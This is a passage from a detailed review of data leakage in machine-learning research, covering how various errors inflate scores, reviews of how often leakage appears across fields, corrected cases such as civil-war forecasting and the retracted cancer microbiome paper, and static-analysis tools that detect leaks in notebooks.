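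Small samples also make the effect of a leak unpredictable. When Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted reasoning scores from random subsets of 100 children, splitting families changed r by −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 children, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. Part of this variation is due to chance, because the clean and leaky analyses divide the children differently. Taking the median over ten sets of folds reduced most of the effects, but not those of feature selection and duplicated participants.

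### How the model and the clean score change the damage

A model benefits from duplicates only if it memorizes individual rows. Roth copied 10% of the test rows into the training set and tested six algorithms, while Sharma copied 20% and tested three. Roth's figures are the average inflation divided by its standard deviation across datasets, so they measure how consistent the effect is rather than how large.

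| Model | Roth, inflation in standard deviations | Sharma, AUC inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.37 | not tested |
| Logistic regression | 0.44 | 0.007 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 | not tested |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.026 |
| Nearest neighbors | 1.01 | 0.014 |
| Single decision tree | 1.11 | not tested |

Naive Bayes and logistic regression summarize the whole training set in a few numbers per feature, so one copied row hardly affects them. An unrestricted decision tree keeps splitting until it fits every training row, including any copied rows.

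In Sharma's benchmark, leakage from feature selection inflated the AUC of logistic regression and nearest neighbors by 0.025 but that of random forests by only 0.007, perhaps because forests can ignore useless columns that pass selection. Switching to a simpler model would reduce the inflation from one kind of leak but not from feature selection.

A simple formula shows why the clean score matters too. Suppose a model is right on a share a of new rows, a share d of the test rows have copies in the training set, and the model has memorized a share c of those copies. It gets the memorized rows right and the rest at its usual rate, so

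inflation in accuracy = d × c × (1 − a)

Copied rows inflate a low clean score more than a high one, because a low score has more room to rise. If 20% of the test rows have copies in the training set and the model memorizes them all, a clean accuracy of 60% rises by eight points, while one of 95% rises by only one. The results for attention problems and age in the brain data fit this pattern. Sharma's results also fit it. Target encoding raised the AUC by 0.098 on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the clean AUC was 0.70, and by almost nothing on a wine dataset, where the clean AUC was 0.997. The inflation can be very large when nearly every test row has a close relative in the training set, as with slices of one brain.

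### Ranking the errors

The ranking of these errors by how much they inflate the score depends on the data. The table therefore covers ordinary tabular datasets, where rows are independent and outnumber the features, separately from the conditions that make each error worse.

| Error | AUC inflation on ordinary tables | Where it gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling before the split | 0.069 at 2,000 rows | 0.247 at 50 rows; up to 0.34 in radiomics |
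| Target encoding on all rows | 0.021 | 0.059 with two rows per category |
| Best of ten seeds | 0.016 for random forests, none for logistic regression | Small samples; unstable neural networks |
| Choosing the model by the score reported | 0.008 to 0.040 | 0.062 to 0.128 in radiomics |
| Stopping training by the test score | 0.008 | Not compared |
| Feature selection on all rows | 0.001 | 0.02 to 0.15 in radiomics |
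| Scaling on all rows | 0.000 | At most about 0.02 in radiomics |

The radiomics range for feature selection comes from ten datasets. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, found more inflation in datasets with fewer rows per feature. With 100 patients and 7,105 features, selecting features before cross-validation gave an AUC of 1.000, while the correct procedure gave 0.854.

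Group leakage and illegitimate features are missing from the table because these studies barely tested them. Roth had only one dataset with groups, a log of ad clicks, where ignoring the groups added 0.01 to the score. Most public datasets no longer include patient or customer numbers, so researchers can't split them by person. Roth also tested no images or text, and therefore limits the ranking to tabular data with independent rows. Group leakage caused the 28-point gap on brain scans, so the errors missing from Roth's ranking may be the worst ones in medicine.

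Roth argues that textbooks give the most prominence to the error that matters least, scaling before the split. There is good evidence that this error is usually harmless. Besides Roth and Sharma, Demircioğlu (2024), in *The effect of feature normalization methods in radiomics*, tested seven ways of scaling on 15 datasets, 13 of which had more features than rows. Scaling before cross-validation typically changed the average AUC by about 0.001. The largest change on any dataset was 0.022, from an uncommon method that compresses values using a curved function.

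The part of the claim about textbooks has much less support, because Roth did not count what they cover. The well-known example by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman and the demonstration in scikit-learn's user guide are both about feature selection. Roth also develops software that blocks these errors, but says the ranking came from the measurements and was not chosen to suit the software.

The finding about scaling does not extend to every step that ignores the labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, found that rescaling, merging rare categories and keeping the features with the highest variance can all bias cross-validation substantially. They called for more research on small samples with many features. A team that learns only that "preprocessing before the split is harmless" could also conclude that oversampling and target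 encoding are safe, since they happen at the same point in a script. Roth still recommends fitting every step inside the fold.

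## How common are these errors in published research?

Nobody has checked a random sample of all research that uses machine learning, so the evidence on how often these errors occur comes from reviews of individual fields. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article lists 22 such reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. Their Princeton project page, last updated in May 2024, lists 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 papers with leakage.

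### The list and its entries

Kapoor and Narayanan compiled a list of publications in which researchers had documented errors in their own field. Fields use different names for the same mistake, which makes a systematic search difficult, so Kapoor and Narayanan call the list a lower bound and do not present it as a coherent sample. Some entries are reviews of more than 100 papers, and others are critiques of a single paper.

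Only 20 of the 41 entries include the number of papers examined. The table below shows ten of these. Where a row lists several errors, the number of papers with each one is unknown.

| Field and year of the review | Papers examined | Papers with errors | Share | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 | 17 | 100% | Dependent samples |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% | Illegitimate features; temporal leakage; dependent samples |
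| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% | Five types, including joint feature selection |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% | No test set; joint preprocessing; illegitimate features; others |
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 59 | 42 | 71% | Dependent samples |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 | 68% | Joint feature selection |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% | No test set; joint preprocessing |
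| COVID-19 imaging, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% | No test set; duplicates; sampling bias |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% | Temporal leakage |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% | Dependent samples |

Across all 20 entries, 560 of 1,014 papers had an error, or 55%. The share was above half in 11 of the 20.

### What the totals cannot show

The 55% is not an estimate for machine-learning research in general, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked for errors and found some. People are also more likely to check fields where they already suspect a problem. The list is good evidence that leakage occurs in many fields, but it contains no information about fields where leakage is rare.

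The total of 648 is the sum of the entries, so a paper that two reviews criticized would count twice. Twenty-one entries, covering 88 papers, don't give the number of papers examined, and seven of those entries cover one paper each, such as the one on the Maine hypertension model. The review of court decisions alone supplies almost a quarter of the total.

The count grew from 294 papers to 648, but reviews dated 2023 or 2024 account for only 219 of the 354 additional papers. The other 135 or more apparently came from older reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan had not yet listed, so the growth does not mean that errors became more common.

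The errors on the list also vary widely in seriousness. Joint preprocessing can mean scaling, which is usually harmless, or oversampling, which can make noise look predictive. The list includes the eight preterm-birth studies that tested on a subset of the records, which many researchers would not call leakage. It therefore doesn't show how much a paper's score would fall after correction, or whether its main claim would still hold.

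One bias lowers the totals. Most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they missed any error that the text did not reveal. In their own review of civil-war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers but checked only the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared complete code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, and report that none of these errors could have been caught by reading the papers.

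### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Research on EEG recordings has some of the highest error rates in the newer reviews. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, examined 101 papers on recognizing emotions with the public EEG dataset DEAP. They favored the most cited papers from each year between 2017 and 2023, which other researchers are likely to build on. They looked for four errors: putting segments of one recording on both sides of the split, reducing the number of features using all the data, tuning on all the data, and picking a model or its features by the test score. Eighty-eight papers appeared to have at least one of these, and 46 had two or more.

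The most common error, found in 58 papers, was splitting segments of the same recording between training and test data. It also inflated accuracy the most in Khan and colleagues' own experiments. A classifier that sorted whole DEAP recordings into two emotional states was right about 53% of the time. When they cut each recording into six segments and shuffled them all, accuracy rose above 90%, and with 60 segments it was nearly 100%. When they kept the segments of each recording together, accuracy stayed at about 52%. They saw similar inflation with randomly labeled signals from EEG sensors attached to a watermelon.

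Their error rates also depend heavily on which papers are counted. They rated 66 of the 101 papers valid for feature reduction, including 64 that did not reduce their features. Of the 37 that did, 27 appeared to use all the data, eight were unclear and only two did it properly.

Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, screened 95 papers from recent reviews of the field. In 41, segments of the same person's recording were in both the training and test data. In 34, researchers selected features using all the data. Fourteen papers had both faults, so 61 (64%) had at least one. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for leaky analyses and 86% for clean ones, but these come from different studies, so other differences could explain part of the gap. Six papers provide better evidence because they compare splitting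 by segment with splitting by person on the same data. Across their seven comparisons, average accuracy fell from 99.0% to 88.1% when the data were split by person.

Group leakage is also common where one patient supplies many images. *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* (Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 188 studies of models that recognize instruments and organs in videos of keyhole surgery on the abdomen. Neighboring frames are almost identical, yet 56 of the studies (29.8%) split their data by frame. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications on measuring bone loss around teeth. A full set of dental X-rays has 14 to 20 images of one patient. Only four publications confirmed that they had kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split.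 The other 12 either split by image or did not say, and the review does not count these separately, so the number with leakage could be well below 12.

Young and colleagues reviewed 44 deep-learning studies of Alzheimer's disease and rated 27 at low risk of data leakage and six at high risk. Only two studies met all three of the review's criteria, which were splitting the data by person, testing the model on an independent dataset, and adjusting for confounders such as age and type of scanner. Most studies failed on the last two, since seven had an independent test and eight fully controlled for confounders. A study that lacks both can still have a sound score for the population it sampled, so the figure of two in 44 does not measure how common leakage is.

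Only one of these reviews used a random sample, and it covers experiments on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, estimated that researchers published about 1,585 such experiments between 2019 and 2023, and randomly sampled 101 of them. They found no test on held-out data in 24 papers (24%) and could not tell in another seven. Because the sample was random, the 24% applies to the whole field, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It does not measure leakage in the remaining papers, because Destefanis and colleagues accepted any held-out test, even if the team had shuffled time-ordered data.

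### A review that rated 93% of studies at low risk

Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, reached a very different result. They reviewed 91 studies from 2025 that applied machine learning to MRI or CT scans relevant to neurosurgery, and rated 85 of them at low risk of leakage. In the comparison below, the figures for the EEG reviews cover only faulty splits.

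| Subject | Review | Papers | Judged faulty | Unclear | Faulty or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental X-rays | Hashim and colleagues | 16 | Not separated | Not separated | 75% |
| Emotion from EEG | Khan and colleagues | 101 | 58 | 4 | 61% |
| Schizophrenia from EEG | Racz and Csukly | 95 | 41 | 13 | 57% |
| Surgical video | Carstens and colleagues | 188 | 56 | 23 | 42% |
| Alzheimer's | Young and colleagues | 44 | 6 | 11 | 39% |
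| Software defects | Destefanis and colleagues | 101 | 24 | 7 | 31% |
| Neuroimaging | Sulaimanov and colleagues | 91 | 1 | 5 | 7% |

The way Sulaimanov and colleagues found their papers probably explains part of the difference. They searched the medical research database PubMed for papers that matched at least one of five terms: "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" and "data leakage". Teams that write about these subjects have usually thought about how to test a model. Of the 91 studies, 69 (76%) had tested their model on outside data, compared with 6% to 10% in the earlier reviews of medical imaging that Sulaimanov and colleagues cite. Young and colleagues' selection may also have favored careful work, because they excluded papers without enough detail to judge.

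The rating also depends on what a paper reports. Reviewers rated a study low risk if its training, validation and test sets were clearly separate by patient or by hospital. Preparing the data before splitting it counted against a study, but reviewers could notice this only if the paper described it. Sulaimanov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude subtler leaks that the papers did not describe. The civil-war papers would have passed this kind of check.

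Khan and colleagues were stricter about doubtful wording. They marked a paper invalid if its text gave them reason to believe the team had tuned or reduced features on all the data, though they admit they can't be sure the error occurred in every case. The same vague paragraph could therefore count as an error in one review and as unclear in another. Reviewers can seldom check the code to find out. Only eight of the 101 DEAP papers gave working links to code or trained models, and most of those links had too little material to repeat the experiments. Among the software-defect papers, 19 of 101 linked to their code.

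Some of the difference may be real. The neuroimaging studies all appeared after the 2024 updates of two reporting checklists for medical AI. Testing a model on patients from another hospital also makes it unlikely that the same patient is in both the training and test data, which is the most damaging leak in brain imaging.

Stricter criteria can raise the share of studies judged to be at risk, as two reviews of models that detect bleeding in capsule endoscopy images show. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a tiny camera. Singh and colleagues assessed 104 studies and rated only 2.9% as high risk for their internal validation. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* applied a stricter validation standard to 15 studies, 12 of which were among those 104, and rated only two as low risk. The 15 studies reported a median accuracy of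 98.5%.

Some reviewers use "leakage" to describe a model's input columns rather than how its data was split. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) scored 19 studies this way. A study got two points for using a measurement that defines the disease, such as creatinine, up to two more for columns closely related to such a measurement, and two for values recorded after the diagnosis. Fourteen studies (74%) scored three or more, which they call high leakage. The score does not depend on how a team split its data, so a study that oversampled before the split could score zero. A study with a perfect split could score four for using creatinine to detect existing disease, where creatinine is a legitimate input. The 74% here and the 30% for surgical video measure different things, so averaging them would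 be meaningless.

### Scores without a spread

A few reviewers also checked whether papers report how much their scores vary. Carstens and colleagues found some measure of variability in 72 of the 188 surgical-video studies (38%). Among the software-defect papers that repeated their tests or used several folds, 32 of 83 (39%) reported the spread as well as the average. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers had no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models. These counts include variation from any source, so they do not show how many teams trained with several seeds.

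Khan and colleagues found seven papers whose error bars overlapped the score expected from guessing in at least one task. None of the seven mentioned this in its discussion or limitations.

### Are the errors becoming rarer?

The evidence is limited. Young and colleagues report that the share of Alzheimer's studies at high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 (two of only three studies) to 9.5% in 2022–2023 (two of 21). The remaining 20 studies, all but one from 2020 or 2021, must include the other two at high risk, or 10%. The share therefore hardly changed after the first three studies.

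Destefanis and colleagues sampled about 20 papers from each year to look for a trend and found no change between 2019 and 2023 in the number of problems per paper. That number combines nine kinds of problem, including missing code and paywalled articles, so an improvement in testing could be hidden if other problems became more common. In the capsule endoscopy review, the two studies at low risk for validation date from 2020 and 2021, and no later study was at low risk. Sulaimanov and colleagues found a high proportion of careful studies, which might be a sign of progress, but they reviewed a single year and describe the result as a snapshot.

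To measure a trend, reviewers would need to apply the same criteria to random samples of papers from different years, preferably with access to the code. The samples would also need to be larger than those in the software audit. With 20 papers a year, the estimated rate of an error that affects 30% of a field's papers would have a margin of about 20 percentage points either way, so only a very large change between years would be detectable.

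## Which published conclusions changed when the errors were corrected?

A paper can contain leakage and still be right about its main point, so somebody has to repeat the analysis without the error to find out. Researchers have done this for civil war forecasts and for a cancer test based on microbes. For brain scans that predict whether a depression treatment will work, critics have removed the doubtful studies from the average.

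### Forecasting civil war

In a dataset that Håvard Hegre and Nicholas Sambanis published in 2006, a civil war began in only 115 of 7,140 country-years (one country in one year). Political scientists had long applied logistic regression to such data, mostly to explain past wars. Between 2016 and 2019, four teams reported in leading journals that complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil wars better than logistic regression did. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of 12 papers and found leakage only in these four. The other eight papers contained no claim that complex models were better.

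David Muchlinski and three colleagues published the most influential of the four in 2016. They trained a random forest and three older logistic models on the Hegre and Sambanis data, then tested them on new data from after 2000. More than 95% of the values in the new data were missing, which the article does not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The team filled the gaps in the training and test rows together, using a program that treats the outcome as one more column. When the program filled in a country's agricultural exports, it therefore used whether a war had started there.

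The appendix to the Princeton preprint shows how filling in missing values affected agricultural exports, the most important variable in the random forest. In the original data, the values for war years and peace years overlapped heavily. The filled-in training values did not overlap at all, and the filled-in peace values in the test set fell in nearly the same narrow range as those in the training set. A random forest can learn such a range, but logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so it can learn only that the risk rises or falls as the variable increases. A simulation in the same appendix uses one variable whose average differs by one standard deviation between war and peace, so the best possible accuracy without leakage is 69%. Accuracy rose as more of the variable's values were deleted and refilled in the same way.

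Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) downloaded the filled-in version of the older data that Muchlinski's team had released and split it into training and test rows themselves, instead of using the post-2000 test data. The outcomes had already influenced the filled-in values, so no split could separate the outcomes from those values. Kapoor and Narayanan ran Wang's strongest models with nested cross-validation on the filled-in table and still got an AUC of 0.94. They also found 777 rows marked "peace" whose outcome was missing in the original data. They could not tell why, because Muchlinski's team had not shared the code for that step.

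Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen (2019) made a different mistake in a paper mainly about predicting Supreme Court rulings, with civil war as an extra example. In the civil war example, they used every column except the outcome as an input, including counts of wars in progress from three other datasets and columns that have a value only when a war has started.

| Paper | Measure | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
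|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski's team, 2016 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, 2019 | Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

The table gives the best logistic model in each column, which is not always the same one. The lead over logistic regression in AUC remains only in Wang's paper, where it shrinks from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, the best logistic model was ahead, 0.80 to 0.77.

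The 99.0% accuracy in the last row is less impressive beside the 97.5% achieved by predicting the same outcome as the year before. This simple rule does well because the outcome in the code from Kaufman's team was whether a war was in progress, and wars often last for years. The team compared its models with a weaker rule, always predicting peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. None of the corrected models beat the rule based on the previous year.

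The corrected scores are uncertain too. Muchlinski's test data contain only 19 war onsets, so an AUC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.07 by a standard formula. The gap between 0.64 and 0.68 is too small to show that logistic regression is better. Kapoor and Narayanan also say they don't endorse using a test set with 95% of its values missing. For the two papers that reused the data, they filled in the missing values in the training and test rows separately, but with the same program, which needs the outcome column to run. Some leakage may therefore remain in those corrected scores, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe as a possible upper bound.

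In an early draft, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2021) suggested that the leaks favored complex models because leakage can add intricate patterns to the data, which flexible models are better at picking up. If so, a field with many leaky comparisons would tend to conclude that complex models are better even where they are not.

One of the other eight papers had no leak but made a claim its data could not support. Blair and Sambanis (2020) reported that a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate had an AUC of 0.85, higher than those of its rivals. Their test set had 15,744 rows but only 11 war onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95% confidence interval at 0.66 to 0.95, and none of the four differences from rival models was statistically significant. Blair and Sambanis had also computed the AUC from a smoothed ROC curve, and their model's advantage disappears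 without the smoothing.

### The civil-war authors' replies

In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* (2019), Marcel Neunhoeffer and Sebastian Sternberg argued that Muchlinski's article had used one cross-validation both to tune the random forest and to measure its performance, and that the model's claimed advantage did not hold up in a correct analysis. Wang's paper was a separate letter about the same article. The journal received the two letters independently, and they led to its first replication forum (Gill 2018, *Adventures in Replication*).

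The original team, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018) and admitted that two of their figures were wrong. They had also posted the wrong code and data for the post-2000 test and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the analysis from scratch, got similar results, and concluded, "we stand by our findings."

As support, they cited Wang's replication and the paper by Colaresi and Mahmood. Both relied on the filled-in data that the team had released, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The reply also came before Kapoor and Narayanan discovered the imputation error, which neither of the two earlier critiques had identified and which was still in the revised code. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for responding to drafts, but do not report what they said.

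### The cancer microbiome

In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that tumors carry distinctive traces of microbes. They searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering 33 types of cancer, for the DNA of bacteria and viruses. Machine-learning models then identified the type of cancer from these traces, most with 95% to 100% accuracy. Some worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

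The New York Times (2023) reported that the data appeared to show a virus known only from shrimp in adrenal tumors and a bacterium known only from seaweed in bladder tumors. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer published the first warning in August 2023, in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) then reanalyzed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* and found two serious errors, one of which was leakage.

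The other error was in the bacterial counts. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumor are human. Poore's team discarded reads that matched a standard human genome and compared the rest with a library of microbial genomes. Matching is imperfect, so between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads remained in the average sample. The library did not include the human genome, and many of its unfinished bacterial genomes contained mislabeled pieces of human DNA, so the software counted human reads as bacteria. In bladder cancer, Poore's team had found an average of 560,000 reads of *Streptococcus* per sample, while the reanalysis found 36.

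The leak came from normalization, a step meant to remove differences between laboratories and sequencing methods. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads of the shrimp virus, and it had just two. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumors had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could identify most adrenal tumors from that number alone, although none of them contained the virus. The virus was the most heavily weighted input in one of the published models for this cancer.

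Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether normalization alone could produce the published accuracy. They selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data could not distinguish cancer types. They replaced each zero with its normalized value and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumors. The models identified cancer types with a median sensitivity of 94% and median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 models had an AUC at least as high as the published one.

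This is strong evidence that the normalized values contained the cancer type, but it does not show how the type got there. Gihawi and colleagues suspect the "supervised" part of the method, which uses information about each sample as well as its counts, but they could not locate the mistake. Aaron Thomason offered another explanation in a comment on Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). He had rerun the published code and found that 58 genomes it had marked for removal, including the shrimp virus, were still in the data.

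Knight's group defended the work in *Oncogene* in February 2024, concluding from new analyses with updated methods that signatures specific to each cancer type do exist in the data. *Nature* sent the criticisms and responses to expert reviewers and retracted the paper on June 26, 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. By then the paper had been cited 610 times and had helped launch a start-up, Micronoma.

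According to the retraction notice, some of the findings are affected and the corresponding conclusions no longer have support. Gihawi and colleagues go further, calling the near-perfect association "a fiction". Neither rules out a weaker link. Scientists already accept that particular microbes contribute to some cancers, as *Helicobacter pylori* does to stomach cancer. Steven Salzberg, who led the reanalysis, told MDedge, a medical news site, that he could not prove there is no cancer microbiome.

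Gihawi and colleagues list 12 studies by other teams that had built on the data, most of them using the normalized table. One claimed to predict breast cancer survival from 15 microbes, including a genus from deep-sea hot vents. Their paper's online reference list now marks one of the 12 as retracted, a 2022 study by Hermida and colleagues that predicted how patients would fare. The other 11 are not marked as retracted, but that does not mean their results are sound. They depend on the bad data to different degrees. One is mainly about estimating the share of immune cells in a tumor, and its main conclusion may not need the microbial data.

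### Brain scans and depression treatment

A field's conclusion can be right even if about half of its accuracy claims are doubtful. In 2024, Long and colleagues combined studies that predicted whether people with major depression would respond to treatment, and concluded that models using MRI scans did better than models using clinical information. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) read the underlying papers and found signs of leakage in at least 20 of the MRI studies (45%) and five of the clinical ones (38%). In these studies, the researchers had selected features using all the patients, including the test patients.

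Long and colleagues measured performance by the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio:

log DOR = ln( sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) ) + ln( specificity / (1 − specificity) )

A model that guesses scores zero. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the score can be converted into an accuracy, which is easier to picture:

| Inputs | Log DOR, all studies | Log DOR, without suspected leakage | Equivalent accuracy, before and after |
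|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 2.53 | 2.02 | 78%, 73% |
| Clinical information | 1.62 | 1.32 | 69%, 66% |

The MRI models stayed ahead, but their lead in log DOR fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Van de Mortel and van Wingen call the remaining advantage much smaller and less certain. "Less certain" is better supported than "much smaller", because the lead shrank by only about a quarter. Its p-value is now 0.04, and a slightly different analysis might push it over the usual threshold of 0.05. The results of the remaining studies also vary much more than Long and colleagues had reported.

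These figures come from excluding studies. Nobody reran the 25 suspect analyses, so their scores without the errors are unknown, and the remaining studies may differ from them in other ways, such as the treatments they covered. Many of the remaining MRI studies also used leave-one-out cross-validation, which gives unstable estimates in small samples.

### What each correction required

| Case | Effect on the conclusion | What the critics used |
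|---|---|---|
| Civil war | The advantage of complex models disappeared or shrank to 0.01 | The code and data of 12 papers |
| Cancer microbiome | *Nature* retracted the paper | The raw counts, the normalized values, the published code and 1,255 of the original samples |
| Depression treatment | The MRI advantage shrank | The text of the papers and their published scores |

Running the civil-war code gave nearly the published scores for three of the four papers and the published ranking of models for the fourth, so it would not have exposed the leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan had to read the code line by line, and one of the 12 papers had more than 10,000 lines. They also needed the Hegre and Sambanis data from before anyone filled in the missing values. They could not check three other forecasting papers, which did not come with complete code and data.

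Finding the error in the cancer case required the data from before and after normalization. Anyone with only the normalized table would have seen an unusual value for the shrimp virus in adrenal tumors and could have taken it for a discovery, because only the raw counts showed that there was no virus.

Van de Mortel and van Wingen needed much less, and their method could be applied to any meta-analysis. But it finds only leaks that researchers describe in their own papers, so the corrected MRI figure of 2.02 may still be too high.

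Publishing a correction can also be difficult. Muchlinski and colleagues wrote in their reply that scholars who point out mistakes risk angering colleagues for no professional benefit unless journals agree to print the results. *Nature* attached its retraction to the flawed paper four years after publication. Kapoor and Narayanan published their corrections in *Patterns*, a data science journal, so someone reading one of the four civil-war papers in its original journal could easily miss them.

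## What catches or prevents these errors, and how well does it work?

Many of these errors come down to a few lines of code in the wrong order, and static analysis tools can look for them without running the code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents one for Jupyter notebooks, in which many researchers write and run their analyses piece by piece.

### Following the data through a program

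This short program, adapted from their example, contains all three errors that the analysis looks for:

```python
selector = SelectPercentile(chi2, percentile=50).fit(X_all, y)
X = selector.transform(X_all)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)

logistic = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
ridge = RidgeClassifier().fit(X, y)

logistic_score = logistic.score(X_test, y_test)
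ridge_score = ridge.score(X_test, y_test)
```

The analysis goes through it in five steps:

1. It works out which variable feeds which. Here `X_test` comes from `X`, which comes from `X_all`.
2. It labels each operation by what it does to the rows. Some operations treat each row alone, such as replacing gaps with a fixed value. Others combine rows, such as computing a mean or fitting the selector, or make new rows from old ones, as SMOTE does. Yang and colleagues sorted the functions of popular Python libraries into these groups by hand.
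3. It decides which tables share rows. It assumes that `X_train` and `X_test` are properly separate because a split produced them, unless the program had oversampled the rows first.
4. It infers the role of each table from its use. Data that the program passes to `fit` are training data. Data that it scores once count as test data, and data that it scores repeatedly count as validation data, since the code does not reveal what the researcher intended.
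5. It applies three rules.

| Yang and colleagues' name | Rule | In the program above |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing leakage | The training data depend on an operation that also used test rows | The selector learns from all the rows |
| Overlap leakage | The training data share rows with the data that score the model | `ridge` trains on `X`, which includes the test rows |
| Multi-test leakage | No model has a score on data used only once | Both models use `X_test`, and no other test data exist |

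Overlap leakage includes oversampling before the split, and multi-test leakage is a form of test-set selection.

Yang and colleagues checked 100 random notebooks by hand and compared the results with the program's warnings. The program could read 94 of the notebooks. It raised 41 warnings, of which 40 were right, and missed 19 of the 59 leaks, so its precision was 97.6% and its recall 67.8%. Six of the misses involved libraries the program did not cover, and three involved a model saved to or loaded from a file.

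They also report an accuracy of 92.9%, which later papers often quote. This figure counts three yes-or-no answers per notebook, one for each type of leak, and most of the correct answers are "no". A program that never raised a warning would have been right on 223 of the 282 answers, or 79%. The recall is more informative, and it means that a notebook without warnings may still have a leak.

Checking by hand is also hard. The first person to label the notebooks mislabeled seven of the 100, and a second expert helped correct them. In notebooks with preprocessing leakage, the faulty step was on average 293 lines from where the model used the data.

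### How many public notebooks have a leak

Yang and colleagues then ran the analysis on all 107,603 notebooks in GitHub repositories created in September 2021 that used a supported machine-learning library. It flagged 29.6% of them.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from GitHub | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
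| In repositories with ten or more stars | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

The 29.6% figure is probably too low an estimate of the share of notebooks with leaks. The hand check found at least one leak in 40 of the 100 notebooks, which puts the true share between about 30% and 50%. About a third of the notebooks never trained a model, so the share among those that did must be higher.

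However, the figure is a poor guide to how many scores are inflated. Scaling was among the most common causes of preprocessing leakage, and scaling on all the rows usually doesn't change the score. When Yang and colleagues reran some of the notebooks without the leak, the accuracy often barely changed. A multi-test warning can also be false if the author compared models in the notebook and ran the final test elsewhere. The figure does not apply to published research, because the sample consists of public notebooks of every kind, including homework.

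The results show that knowing about leakage is not enough to prevent it. Tutorial authors presumably know the rules, yet about one tutorial in six received a warning. Only 5.5% of the notebooks used pipeline objects, and 18.1% of those had preprocessing leakage anyway, often because their authors had left some of the preparation outside the pipeline.

### A stricter definition of separate data

*Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, starts from a mathematical definition under which a program has no leak if changing one row of its input never changes both the training data and the test data.

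Suppose a program scales a column containing 3, 9, 9 and 9 to run from 0 to 1, then uses the first two rows for training and the last two for testing. The training rows become 0 and 1, and the test rows both become 1. If the first value were 9 instead of 3, all four values would be equal and the program would turn them all into 0. The program leaks because changing a training row changes the test rows. If it had split the rows first and scaled each half separately, the test rows would both have been 0 in either case.

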